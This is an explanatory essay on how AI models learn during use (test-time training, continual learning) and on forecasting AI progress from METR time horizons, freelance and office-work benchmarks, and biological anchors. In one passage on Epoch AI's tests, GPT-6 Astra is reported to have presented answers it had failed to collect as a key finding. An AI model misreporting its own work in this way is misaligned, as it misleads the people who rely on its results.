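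In one recorded run, GPT-5.5 had to reproduce the analysis behind the first detection of gravitational waves. Over 12 hours it submitted 224 versions, 27 of which improved its best score by at least a tenth of a point, and the score rose from 42.8 to 67.0. The largest jump came after the judge's feedback showed that one part, the speed and separation of the two black holes, accounted for most of the missing points. GPT-5.5 then stopped changing everything at once and concentrated on that part. It was learning from feedback in the ordinary sense, although it needed about eight attempts for each improvement.

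### What in-context learning cannot yet do

Context windows still hold little experience. A window of a million tokens holds about 750,000 words, which is less than a child in a talkative household hears in a month. Agents can write notes and summaries to save space, but these don't fully replace the original text. Opus 4.8 was tested on 42 of the *EdgeBench* tasks with windows of a million and 200,000 tokens, and could keep files in both cases. It scored 5.8 points higher with the larger window after two hours and 4.4 points higher after twelve. A skill that takes a person years of varied experience to learn would have to fit into a window in a much shorter form, and neither benchmark tests that.

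Both benchmarks also give feedback quickly. The gravitational-wave agent got a result every few minutes. If results came once a month, as they might in a biology laboratory or a political campaign, an improvement that took eight attempts would take eight months. Agents would then need to learn far more from each result, and tests with fast feedback don't measure whether they can.

Other benchmarks cover learning from material prepared in advance. *EdgeBench* lists CL-bench, which has 1,899 short tasks on learning from a supplied context, and Continual Learning Bench, which has six controlled sequences of tasks. Neither depends much on what the agent chooses to explore, so a good result would show that a model learns well from the material it is given, which is only part of coping with an unfamiliar situation.

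A model also loses what it learns in the context window when the window closes, unless someone saves its notes or changes its weights. ARC Prize's human testers played about nine games in a session, and by the ninth they knew the format and perhaps some of the designers' habits. GPT-6 Astra started its last game with no more experience than it had for its first.

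## Changing the weights after deployment

Test-time training gets around the closing window by changing the model's weights while it is in use. The software first turns the material at hand, such as a few solved examples, into a small training set $D$. The model predicts the answers, and each weight moves a little in the direction that reduces the loss $L$:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla L(\theta; D)$$

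Here $\theta$ is the weights, $\nabla L$ is the gradient, which measures how the loss changes as each weight changes, and $\eta$ is the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. After one or more steps, the model answers the real question with the new weights $\theta'$. The software then either restores the old weights or keeps the new ones.

Suppose a model has a single weight $w = 2$ and outputs $wx$ for any input $x$. A user gives it one example, with input 2 and correct output 6. The model predicts 4, so its squared error is 4 and the gradient is −8. With a learning rate of 0.05, $w$ rises to 2.4, and four more steps take it to 2.92. For an input of 3, the model now outputs 8.8, up from 6 before the update. The rule behind the example, multiplying by three, gives 9.

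| | What changes | How long it lasts | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | Only the text in the window | Until the window closes, unless someone saves notes | Attention has to search a growing text for every new token |
| Test-time training | A temporary copy of some weights | One task, or as long as someone keeps the copy | Extra training before or during each answer |
| Continual learning | The weights the model uses from then on | Weeks or months | Protecting older skills and testing the model again |

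To save memory, developers often freeze the original weights and train only an adapter, a small set of extra weights that they can store or delete separately.

### Practising on a puzzle before answering it

Akyürek, Damani and colleagues (2024), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Test-Time Training for Few-Shot Learning*, applied the method to the first ARC benchmark. Each puzzle comes with two to seven solved examples. The researchers withheld the solution to one example, gave the model the other examples, and trained it to produce the missing solution. They repeated this for each example and for rotated, reflected and recoloured versions, creating up to 250 practice puzzles. The model then attempted the real puzzle, and they started the next one with a fresh adapter.

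On the 400 public puzzles, the method raised the score of a model with 8 billion parameters from 18.3% to 47.1%. Combining it with another team's model and program-writing system brought the score to about 62%, compared with 60.2% for the average person, though a similar combination got only 47.5% on hidden puzzles. Much of the gain came from knowledge the researchers supplied. A smaller model solved 55% fewer puzzles without the rotated and recoloured copies, and making useful copies required knowing that the rules of such puzzles still hold after rotation.

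The same trick isn't available on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 27 varied reasoning tasks. With ten examples per task, in-context learning scored 50.5%, and adding test-time training raised this to 57.8%. Both methods had the same ten examples, so this is a real gain in sample efficiency, though it required extra computation. But on one task, which involved evaluating logical expressions step by step, the score fell from 85.7% to 80.4%.

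### Training while reading

A model can also train on the text it is reading. In ordinary attention, the work for each new token grows with the length of the text. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* (Tandon, Dalal et al., 2025) describes a model that limits attention to the most recent 8,000 tokens and stores what came earlier in its weights. After every 1,000 tokens, the model takes a training step on predicting those tokens. Only some of the layers in the last quarter of the network change, and each is paired with a fixed layer that protects what the model learned in pretraining.

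This works poorly if the starting weights come from ordinary training, which optimizes the predictions made before any update. Tandon and colleagues instead train the starting weights to give low loss after the updates. As in the coin example, a slow outer learner prepares a fast inner one, but here the inner learner also changes weights.

On a text of 128,000 tokens, the 3-billion-parameter model ran 2.7 times faster than one with full attention and predicted text slightly better. Part of the improvement in prediction can't come from learning during use, because it appears within the first 1,000 tokens, before the weights have changed. Tandon and colleagues suggest that the model's starting weights predict better because they only have to suit the next stretch of text.

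The model also loses details. When the researchers hid a passkey in a text of 128,000 tokens, a model with full attention found it 99% of the time and theirs found it 6% of the time. Compression keeps what generally helps predict the text and drops a number that looks irrelevant, which is a serious weakness if that number is a password or a dose. Pretraining at the usual short lengths is also 3.4 times slower than for an ordinary model, because each training step has to account for the later updates.

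### Lessons a model writes for itself

Training directly on a new text teaches a model little. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) tested a 7-billion-parameter model on questions about short passages it couldn't see while answering. The model answered 32.7% correctly with no training and 33.5% after training on the passages. It reached 39.7% when it first wrote out implications of the passages and trained on those as well.

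The researchers then used reinforcement learning to improve the lessons. The model wrote several sets of implications, the researchers trained a separate copy of the model on each set, and they rewarded the set whose copy answered questions best. After two rounds, the score was 47.0%, just above the 46.3% that the same model got from lessons written by the much larger GPT-4.1. Each trial took 30 to 45 seconds because scoring a set of lessons required training and testing a model.

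The model learned more from a passage when it wrote useful notes on it, as a student would. But Zweiger and colleagues chose passages that the model could already understand in its context window, so for a text this short, keeping it there is still better.

### 25,600 attempts at one problem

In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model on one hard problem while the model tries to solve it. Their method, TTT-Discover, runs 50 rounds with 512 attempts each. A program scores every attempt, the weights change, and later attempts start from promising earlier solutions. Only the best solution matters, so the average attempt can be poor.

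Ordinary reinforcement learning suits that goal badly. Suppose four attempts at a faster program get rewards of 0, 1, 1 and 1.05, where 1 equals the current record. GRPO, the method in DeepSeek-AI's run, encourages all three working programs almost equally. TTT-Discover uses an exponential weighting instead. Leaving out a penalty for straying too far from the original model, it is

$$A_i = \frac{e^{\beta R_i}}{\text{mean}(e^{\beta R})} - 1$$

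where $R_i$ is the reward of attempt $i$ and a larger $\beta$ favours the best attempt more strongly. The last column uses $\beta = 40$.

| Attempt | Reward | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage in TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fails | 0 | −1.73 | −1.00 |
| Equals the record | 1 | 0.54 | −0.57 |
| Equals the record | 1 | 0.54 | −0.57 |
| Beats the record | 1.05 | 0.65 | 2.15 |

Training now discourages programs that only match the record. Using an open model with 120 billion parameters, at about $500 per run, Yuksekgonul and colleagues produced a graphics-chip program that runs in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry in a competition. On a different chip, the time fell by half. They also improved a known bound in a problem posed by Paul Erdős, though only from 0.380924 to 0.380876.

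This method extends what a model can do without making it an efficient learner. It needs thousands of attempts, a program that can grade them finely, and a problem where failure has no consequences. It also keeps only the solution, so the next problem starts from the original weights.

Researchers have since tried to reduce the computation such updates require and to combine them with other methods. *Learning to Predict Distributions over Weight Updates for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) trains a second network to predict a useful weight change directly from a single question. *SIA* (2026) reuses the TTT-Discover objective and also lets the system revise its own harness, and *TIMA* (2026) trains an agent's memory on records of the agent's own work.

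### Why lasting learning is harder

Keeping the changes can make a model lose abilities it learned earlier, which researchers call catastrophic forgetting. Temporary updates avoid this problem. In the one-weight model, training on a new task that requires leaving numbers unchanged would move $w$ from 3 to 1, and the model could no longer multiply by three. A network with billions of weights usually has settings that suit both tasks, but training on the new task alone does nothing to keep the weights near them.

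In Zweiger and colleagues' experiment, the model gradually got worse on earlier passages as it trained on new ones. *Continual Learning in Transition* (2026), a survey, cites a study by Luo and colleagues in which repeated rounds of instruction training eroded domain knowledge, reasoning and reading comprehension. Between 1 and 7 billion parameters, larger models forgot more. Frontier models are far larger than that, so this trend is weak evidence of how they behave.

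Networks can also become worse at learning. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that standard networks trained on long series of tasks, including image recognition, eventually learned no better than a shallow network. A developer could therefore eliminate forgetting and still end up with a model that has stopped improving.

Another danger is training on bad data, because nobody checks most answers after deployment. *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a form of test-time reinforcement learning that samples several answers and treats the most common one as correct. If 9 of 16 samples share the same mistake, training makes that mistake more likely. *No Time Like the Present* (2026) describes a similar problem for agents. A stuck agent keeps writing the same failed ideas, and training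 on that text reinforces them. The paper proposes giving less weight to phrases that repeat earlier training text.

Users can also supply false or malicious material. If each user's copy learns separately, the developer has a different model to test for every user, and safety tests go out of date as the copies change.

### Protecting what a model already knows

The simplest protection against forgetting is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training. In *Continual Instruction Tuning for LLM-based Management of Continuum Resources* (2026), replay nearly eliminated forgetting in a 2-billion-parameter model that manages computing resources. But the developer has to store old examples, which privacy rules may forbid. *CLaaS* (2026) replays experience from the places where a model is deployed.

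Han, Song and Park (2026), in *A Deafening Silence*, looked for ways to prevent forgetting without using a model's old data. They froze different parts of a network and found that forgetting is concentrated in the weights the model uses to produce words that seldom occur in the new text. A model that trains on Korean, for example, can lose some of its ability to write words that the Korean text rarely includes. Changing one line of the training program's update rule removed 39% to 68% of the forgetting in seven stable test configurations, without reducing new learning. Adding replay in one Korean test raised the reduction to 80%. The method targets cases where the new text uses a narrower vocabulary, so it may help less when the old and new skills use the same words.

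*Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) compares current models to people with a form of amnesia who remember the distant past and the present moment but can't form new long-term memories. It proposes a network design called Hope, in which some parts change often and others rarely. The fast parts adapt quickly but soon forget, while the slow parts keep knowledge longer and can help restore some of what the fast parts lose. On three text-classification datasets that introduced new categories over time, Hope was more accurate than the other continual-learning methods tested and than in-context learning, but classification tasks such as sorting bank queries are much simpler than learning a job.

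Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, repeatedly resets a small share of the network's least-used units to random values, which makes those units available for new learning. Their networks kept the ability to learn over long series of tasks, but the experiments don't establish that they remember everything they learned before.

Developers can also distil context into weights. A model first works with notes in its context window, then trains until it gives similar answers without them. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026), a survey, describes versions in which the model does this during a periodic "sleep" phase. Zweiger and colleagues' results give a rough idea of how much a model currently retains after such a transfer. Training on lessons from one passage raised the model's score by about 14 points, but it still answered more than half of the questions incorrectly.

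### Pooling what many copies learn

A surgeon can't copy the skill from one operation into a colleague's brain. Copies of a model can share what they learn, because they have the same weights. If $N$ copies each compute a gradient from their own experience, a developer can average the gradients:

$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\nabla L_i(\theta)$$

For one step, this gives exactly the same result as one model learning from all $N$ experiences together. The results no longer match exactly once the copies have trained separately and their weights have diverged. A developer would then probably do better to train one model on the combined records of the copies' work.

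Ten thousand copies of a model working around the clock gain 240,000 hours of experience a day, or about 120 working years, which is more than a person can gain in a lifetime. A person needs far less experience to learn a job, but pooling the copies' experience can still let the model learn quickly without improving its sample efficiency.

Pooling experience across copies helps less when the experience has to come in sequence. TTT-Discover's 512 attempts in a round can run in parallel, but each of its 50 rounds depends on the one before. If an attempt took a day, as a laboratory experiment might, a run would take at least 50 days however many copies took part. Pooling also can't create more cases of something that happens only a few times a year.

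Different lessons may also interfere with each other. When Zweiger and colleagues trained one model on 200 passages together, it scored 43.8%, compared with 47.0% when they trained on one passage at a time. Akyürek and colleagues found that sharing one adapter across many ARC puzzles reduced the number solved by 24%, while sharing one across the BIG-Bench Hard tasks raised the score. They think the ARC puzzles conflict because they look alike but follow different rules, whereas the BIG-Bench Hard tasks have distinct instructions and several teach related skills. Lessons from thousands of copies doing similar jobs for companies with different house rules might conflict as the ARC puzzles did. Pooling those lessons could also expose one company's secrets to competitors that use the same model.

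### Does learning have to continue in use?

As of late 2026, no leading lab appears to offer a general-purpose model whose weights keep changing as customers use it. Labs update their public models by releasing new versions. The difference is partly one of degree, since releasing a new version every night, trained on that day's work, would be close to continual learning. Tandon and colleagues point out that all users would still have the same model at any given moment, whereas each person learns from their own life.

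Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning and one of Dohare's co-authors, considers frozen weights a basic mistake. He and his former student Khurram Javed founded Oak Lab to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience. Their argument rests on what they call the big world hypothesis. Amii's *AI Seminar Series 2023* (2023) summarises Javed's version as the claim that, for many problems, the world is several orders of magnitude larger than the agent. Such an agent can store only an approximation of the world, and the most useful approximation depends on where the agent is and what it is doing. Since both change, the agent has to keep learning. They argue that neither prior training nor a simulator, which is also much smaller than the world, can replace this.

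In Sequoia Capital's podcast interview *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton says that "all learning is continual" and that people needed no special term for it until recently. He puts language models at about a quarter of intelligence and calls forgetting "totally curable" with the ideas behind continual backpropagation. There is little published evidence for this, because the 2024 experiments measured whether networks could still learn, not whether they retained what they had learned. Oak Lab aims to build a mind with a trillion parameters that keeps learning on 20 watts, roughly the power of a human brain. *The Oak Architecture*, a NeurIPS talk abstract, describes a design in which each weight has its own learning rate, which the agent also learns. In principle, the weights behind an established skill could then change slowly while others changed fast.

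People who prefer long contexts and notes can accept the big world hypothesis and reject the conclusion, because a frozen model can still update its picture of the world by adding to a file of notes. *DYNA* (2026) takes this approach, storing new facts in a linked network outside the model so that learning them can't overwrite its earlier training. A person can read, correct or delete a note, which is very hard to do with a change spread over millions of weights. A company can also reuse its notes with next year's model, while an adapter works only with the model it was trained with.

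Notes are limited because a frozen model has to interpret them with the concepts it already has. Behrouz and colleagues make this objection in technical terms. They argue that the weights that turn words into internal representations stay fixed, which limits what the model can draw from its context. The BIG-Bench Hard result supports them, since changing the weights raised the score by 7.3 points over what the same examples achieved in the context window. But that result came from a small 2024 model that answered without reasoning first. Frontier models with frozen weights have since mastered nearly all of ARC-AGI-3, and in *EdgeBench* an agent that could save files lost only a few points when its context window shrank by four fifths. For work lasting up to a day, the evidence favours notes. Neither benchmark tests an agent over months in the same job, where Sutton and Javed would expect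 a frozen model to fall behind.

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *Richard Sutton*, Dwarkesh Patel summarises the strongest form of Sutton's view as a claim that models can't learn on the job however large they become, so continual learning needs a new architecture that will make today's models obsolete. In a later Dwarkesh Podcast essay, Patel replies that imitating people and learning from experience are complementary, and that a future form of test-time training might reproduce continual learning. If Patel is right, developers could gradually add lasting learning to existing models, which would start with everything they learned in pretraining. If Sutton is right, the change would come from a different kind of system, and the record of today's models would be little help in predicting when.

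## Measures of what AI can do now

Forecasters who track present capability rely most on the time horizon. METR, a research nonprofit, introduced this measure in March 2025 and has since calculated it for many leading models.

### How METR computes a time horizon

METR first needs tasks that take people a known amount of time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used 170 of them, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, such as picking the file most likely to contain a password. One 56-minute task is to work out from examples how to convert data from one format to another and write a program that does it. An eight-hour task is to make a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster. A program scores every result. METR later expanded the set to 228 tasks.

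METR then times skilled people doing the tasks. They have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally get the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. METR takes the geometric mean of the times from successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) points out that METR had no usable timings for 29% of the tasks and relied on an expert's estimate instead.

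Each model attempts each task six to eight times. METR (2026) then fits a curve to the model's successes and failures:

$$p(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for the task, $p(t)$ is the model's chance of success, and $\beta$ measures how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Plotted against the logarithm of $t$, $p(t)$ is an S-shaped logistic curve. At $t = h$ the chance is 50%, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is $h \times (1/4)^{1/\beta}$.

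In the 2025 data, the 80% horizon was about a fifth of the 50% horizon, which corresponds to a $\beta$ of 0.86. A hypothetical model with that slope and a 50% horizon of 10 hours would perform as follows.

| Time a person needs | Model's chance of success |
|---|---|
| 3 minutes | 99% |
| 1 hour | 88% |
| 2 hours | 80% |
| 10 hours | 50% |
| 40 hours | 23% |

A forecaster who needs the model to succeed almost every time should therefore assume it can only handle tasks that take minutes, and one who is worried about an attacker who can try many times without penalty should look at the last row.

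People often misread time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a horizon describes how hard a task is, and that agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they can complete. A two-hour horizon doesn't mean an agent has an even chance on every two-hour task. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of about that length it always succeeded at a third, always failed at a third and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour maths problems don't count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split the work.

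### How far to trust the numbers

Kwa and colleagues found that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. Greenblatt's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) put the doubling time at about 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that it had fallen to about 3.6 months by November 2026. Horizons grow 3.3-fold a year if they double every seven months, and tenfold if they double every 3.6 months. The best model's horizon was about 50 minutes in March 2025. Public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks with checkable answers.

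METR needed the new task set because models could complete nearly all of the old one, which had no tasks over 30 hours. METR also warned that horizons above 16 hours were unreliable. In early 2026, it estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours, but Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours.

Because there are so few long tasks, the estimated horizon depends heavily on the shape of the fitted curve. When METR altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task under 15 minutes, its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the change only added successes. This is because occasional failures on easy tasks make the curve shallower, and a shallower curve gives higher success rates on long tasks. The human times used to measure task length are also uncertain. METR estimates that 80% of single timings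 fall within a factor of about three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four.

These errors affect the trend in time horizons much less than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, carried the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version, while a consistent error in the timings could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The analysis couldn't rule out that stronger people happened to do METR's harder tasks, which would affect the doubling time.

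A doubling also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task is for AI and found almost no difference between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model could therefore go from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon with far less improvement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours would take. Leading models had passed 30 minutes by early 2025, so the similar difficulty of these shorter tasks can't explain the speed of the trend since then.

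### Paid projects and office work

Like other benchmark problems, METR's tasks are cleaner than most jobs. When METR had people judge agents' work as a whole, the agents did substantially worse than under automatic scoring.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tests AI agents on 240 real freelance projects. Judges compare each result with a human professional's and count it as a success if it is at least as good. The best agent at the time succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 working at high effort.

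Anthropic's table gives about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. A general benchmark score would not have predicted such a large lead over Astra. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one number. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports index scores of 166 for Astra and 164 for Claude Fable 5.1, the version before 5.2.

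Epoch AI tested models on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked them against a list of what it expects from an employee. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, October 2026) reports that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. Some of the failures were serious. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment with too low a limit on output length, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about the models it was testing.

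A month later, Hong (2026) tested six models in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* and none met the employee standard on any task, though two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. A model can average 82% without producing any acceptable work, because one bad mistake is enough to spoil a report. Small gains in reliability compound across requirements, as they do across the steps of a long job. A model that met each of ten independent requirements 82% of the time would meet all ten only 14% of the time, but at 95% each it would meet all ten 60% of the time.

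The complete lack of passes also partly reflects which tasks remain in the test. Epoch AI had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try, and its staff now partly automate that step.

### The gap between benchmarks and company records

The writer Ramez Naam (2026) criticizes time horizons using the AI companies' own records. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he estimated horizons for OpenAI's and Google's models from their scores on the Epoch index, then compared these with the horizons the companies report from internal use. At 80% success, the benchmark estimates were 33 times as long as the horizons OpenAI reported and 41 times as long as those Google reported.

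Naam also compares the companies' figures with an estimated 80% horizon of 26.7 hours for the best model of 1 September 2026. That estimate is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, which implies internal horizons of about 12 and 9 minutes. The ratios of 33 and 41 are fairer because they compare each company's record with the estimate for the same model.

Naam's data for OpenAI come from the November edition of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). According to the September edition, OpenAI uses an AI classifier to label whether coding agents did what researchers asked in each session, and excludes sessions where the outcome is unclear. Task lengths are untimed estimates of how long a person would need, and nobody checks beforehand that the requests are possible.

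If the November figures use the same method, three differences between it and METR's could explain much of the gap. One is that METR times testers who are new to each project. When Kwa and colleagues gave some of METR's own software problems to outside contractors, the contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the people who maintained the code. A job that takes an OpenAI researcher 20 minutes might take a newcomer between 100 minutes and 6 hours. If OpenAI's classifier estimates the researcher's time, its horizons will be several times shorter than METR's for the same ability.

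Real work also differs from METR's tasks because some requests are impossible, one of three objections Naam lists in an addendum. People had completed every task in METR's original set at least once. If 15% of real requests can't succeed because a file is missing or the idea was wrong, an agent must succeed at 94% of the possible ones to reach 80% overall. With the slope from the earlier table, the same hypothetical model's 80% horizon would fall from 2 hours to 24 minutes. If 20% of requests were impossible, it would have no 80% horizon.

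The horizons estimated from benchmarks may also be too long. Another objection on Naam's list is that the Epoch index is a poor basis for estimating them. GPT-6 Astra scores 170 on the mathematics part of the index and 164 on software engineering. An estimate based on its overall score of 166 would therefore give it a somewhat longer horizon on software tasks than its software results support.

Naam also lists the possibility that Anthropic is far ahead of the two companies in the comparison. Fable 5.2's results on freelance projects and at Epoch AI lend this some support, but Anthropic hasn't published comparable internal data, and a lead of that size would explain only a small part of a 33-fold gap.

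The gap is much smaller at 50% success. The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents finish 46% of the delegated research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Fitting METR's curve through that figure and the 12-minute horizon at 80% gives a 50% horizon of about two hours. Dividing METR's 27 hours of newcomer time by 5 to 18 gives 1.5 to 5.4 hours of an insider's time. The two-hour estimate falls within that range, so the two measures may agree fairly well at this success rate. The comparison is rough because the contractor figures come from a small set of problems in 2025 and the models differ.

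The agents' internal record is better than it would be without human help. Over the six months before September, researchers had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took four to eight hours, whereas METR's agents work without help.

According to Naam, OpenAI's internal 80% horizon grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the benchmarks would imply. This is a more serious challenge than a constant gap would be. If agents in real use always managed tasks a tenth as long as the benchmarks suggest, forecasters could divide by ten and keep the same growth rate. Growth may have been slower partly because researchers now delegate harder work. OpenAI reports that they increasingly hand over longer and higher-level tasks, and two tasks that each take an hour can differ greatly in difficulty. Four months of data also can't yet show whether real work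 is following a slower trend or just lagging behind the benchmarks.

### What a score leaves out about learning

Chollet's point that developers can raise a model's skill by training it on more data applies to time horizons too. Two models can have the same 10-hour horizon even if one practised on thousands of similar tasks during training and the other worked out an unfamiliar program as it went along.

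*Human vs Machine Mathematical Difficulty on Project Euler* (2026) compares METR's success curve with one that assumes a model's chance of success falls exponentially with the time a person needs. On a large set of maths and programming puzzles, the two curves ranked the models almost identically. The paper says that time horizons summarise results on one benchmark and don't measure how a model solves problems.

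METR has come closest to separating familiar tasks from unfamiliar ones. About 15% of its tasks were public by March 2026, so developers could in principle have trained on them. Leaving these tasks out changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10% for most models, but Opus 4.6's horizon dropped from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Most of that drop came from a few public machine-learning tasks in which the goal is to make something run faster or score higher. Opus 4.6 always succeeded on one of these tasks, which the previous version had failed every time.

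Anthropic told METR that it had not trained the model on the tasks, and METR thinks the model is simply very good at this kind of work. Both could be true if Anthropic had trained it on many other optimisation problems. Keeping a task private stops a model from memorising the answer, but the task may still resemble ones the model was trained on.

Kwa and colleagues also rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, including whether a task was novel and whether the environment changed during it. Models did worse on messier tasks of the same length, but they improved at a similar rate on more and less messy tasks. This is evidence that not all the progress comes from rehearsed problems, but it is weak evidence about novelty in particular, because the ratings combine novelty with 15 other factors.

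Other results suggest that practice accounts for much of the recent speed-up. Epoch AI found that progress had accelerated on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics, where reinforcement learning works best. It found no acceleration on a fourth, in which models had no outside tools, but it had too little early data on that measure to be sure. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), by Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan, describes a "growing chasm" between performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended ones.

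METR's November update included some open-ended tasks. Models had to design new tests of AI systems, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review. But Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on tasks that are hard to score.

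People often learn open-ended work from a few examples and corrections, so this gap may partly reflect sample efficiency. Hong and colleagues gave Fable 5.1 many examples of Epoch AI's graphic style, but its chart was cluttered, while a staff designer's was simple. They list picking up patterns from examples as a weakness of models. Frontier models did far better on the ARC-AGI-3 games, where they got immediate feedback on every move. A folder of good charts, by contrast, comes with no explanation of which features make them good.

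Time horizons also leave out what a worker gains by staying in a job, such as the familiarity with the code that gave METR's maintainers their lead over the contractors. METR starts each model fresh on every task, so a horizon can't show how much the model would improve over months of the same work.

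## How the choice of variable changes the dates

Time horizons leave out what a worker learns on the job, so anyone who uses one to forecast a date has to make an assumption about learning. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, distinguishes two ways of forecasting AI progress. Some forecasters extrapolate from what AI systems can do now and how fast that has changed. Others estimate from first principles how hard a task is, using the computing power of the human brain, the data available for the task, and the cost of telling a learner whether it succeeded.

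Erdil, a former researcher at Epoch AI, thinks extrapolation works well for tasks AI can already partly do and badly for tasks it can't do at all. An influential 2013 paper by Frey and Osborne tied automation to tasks for which a programmer could write explicit rules, and deep learning soon made such rules unnecessary. A 2016 table of what AI could and couldn't do has no entry for programming or mathematics. In 2024 the economist Daron Acemoglu estimated that AI would raise economic output by 0.7% over ten years. He started from the 20% of tasks then exposed to language models, assumed companies would find 23% of those worth automating, and applied a cost saving of about 15%. Erdil finds this reasonable for a slightly better language model, but doesn't expect the list of exposed tasks to stay the same for ten years.

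Erdil's alternative starts from the brain's speed, roughly $10^{15}$ operations a second. A person has lived about a billion seconds by age 30, so $10^{24}$ operations must be enough to train a human-level mind. Frontier developers passed that amount around 2023, and for most tasks they can supply as much data as a person ever sees. On this account they lack only a learning algorithm as good as the brain's, which makes sample efficiency the main obstacle.

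Erdil estimates a date by asking how much computation developers must use before they find such an algorithm. The upper limit is $10^{45}$ operations, a generous bound on what evolution could have used. If developers have used $10^{30}$ so far and every order of magnitude in between is equally likely, a thousandfold increase by 2030 covers 3 of the 15 orders, which gives a 20% chance. Erdil halves this to allow for errors in the model, then says the true figure should be higher because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training. The answer depends mostly on the assumed range, and nobody knows whether finding the algorithm takes a search like evolution's or one good idea.

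In March 2025, Erdil worried that extrapolation would make forecasters expect too little of AI. But extrapolation now gives some of the earliest dates, while Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, according to Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

### Biological anchors

The best-known forecast based on the cost of learning is Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report of 2020. For a model that does about as much computing as a brain, its central calculation was

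$$\text{training compute} = \text{cost per step} \times \text{steps per sample} \times \text{number of samples}$$

A step is one second of the model's activity, and a sample is one attempt, after which the model learns how well it did. Someone learning to catch a ball sees the result after about a second, while someone learning to run a company may wait a year. Cotra considered waits from seconds to years.

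The table uses invented round numbers, with $10^{15}$ operations per step and $10^{13}$ samples except in the last row. The last two columns show how many extra years pass before developers can afford the training if effective compute grows 3.6-fold or 10.7-fold a year. Effective compute is computation adjusted for how efficiently developers use it.

| Wait for each result | Operations needed | Extra years at 3.6-fold | Extra years at 10.7-fold |
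|---|---|---|---|
| 1 second | $10^{28}$ | 0 | 0 |
| 1 day | $9 \times 10^{32}$ | 8.9 | 4.8 |
| 1 year | $3 \times 10^{35}$ | 13.5 | 7.3 |
| 1 day, with 10,000 times fewer samples | $9 \times 10^{28}$ | 1.7 | 0.9 |

In this formula, a learner that needs 10,000 times fewer samples also needs 10,000 times less computation, so better sample efficiency brings the date forward by years. The shift is smaller if effective compute grows faster.

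Cotra's median date was in the early 2050s. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, a review from February 2026, attributes the late date to her underestimate of growth in effective compute. She expected it to grow 3.6-fold a year, but it grew 10.7-fold. Her model required effective compute to grow by about twelve orders of magnitude, which takes 22 years at the lower rate and under 12 at the higher one. The largest error was in algorithmic progress, which she estimated at about 30% a year and Epoch AI later estimated at 200%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image recognition, and she warned that she had spent less time on this input than on any other. When John Crox put Epoch AI's figures into a 2023 version of the model, its date for human-level AI moved from 2043 to 2030.

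That 200% includes changes that don't improve sample efficiency. Steven Byrnes also estimated about 30% a year for better learning methods, excluding the Transformer. Cotra's figure may therefore have been about right for learning but badly wrong for the quantity her formula required.

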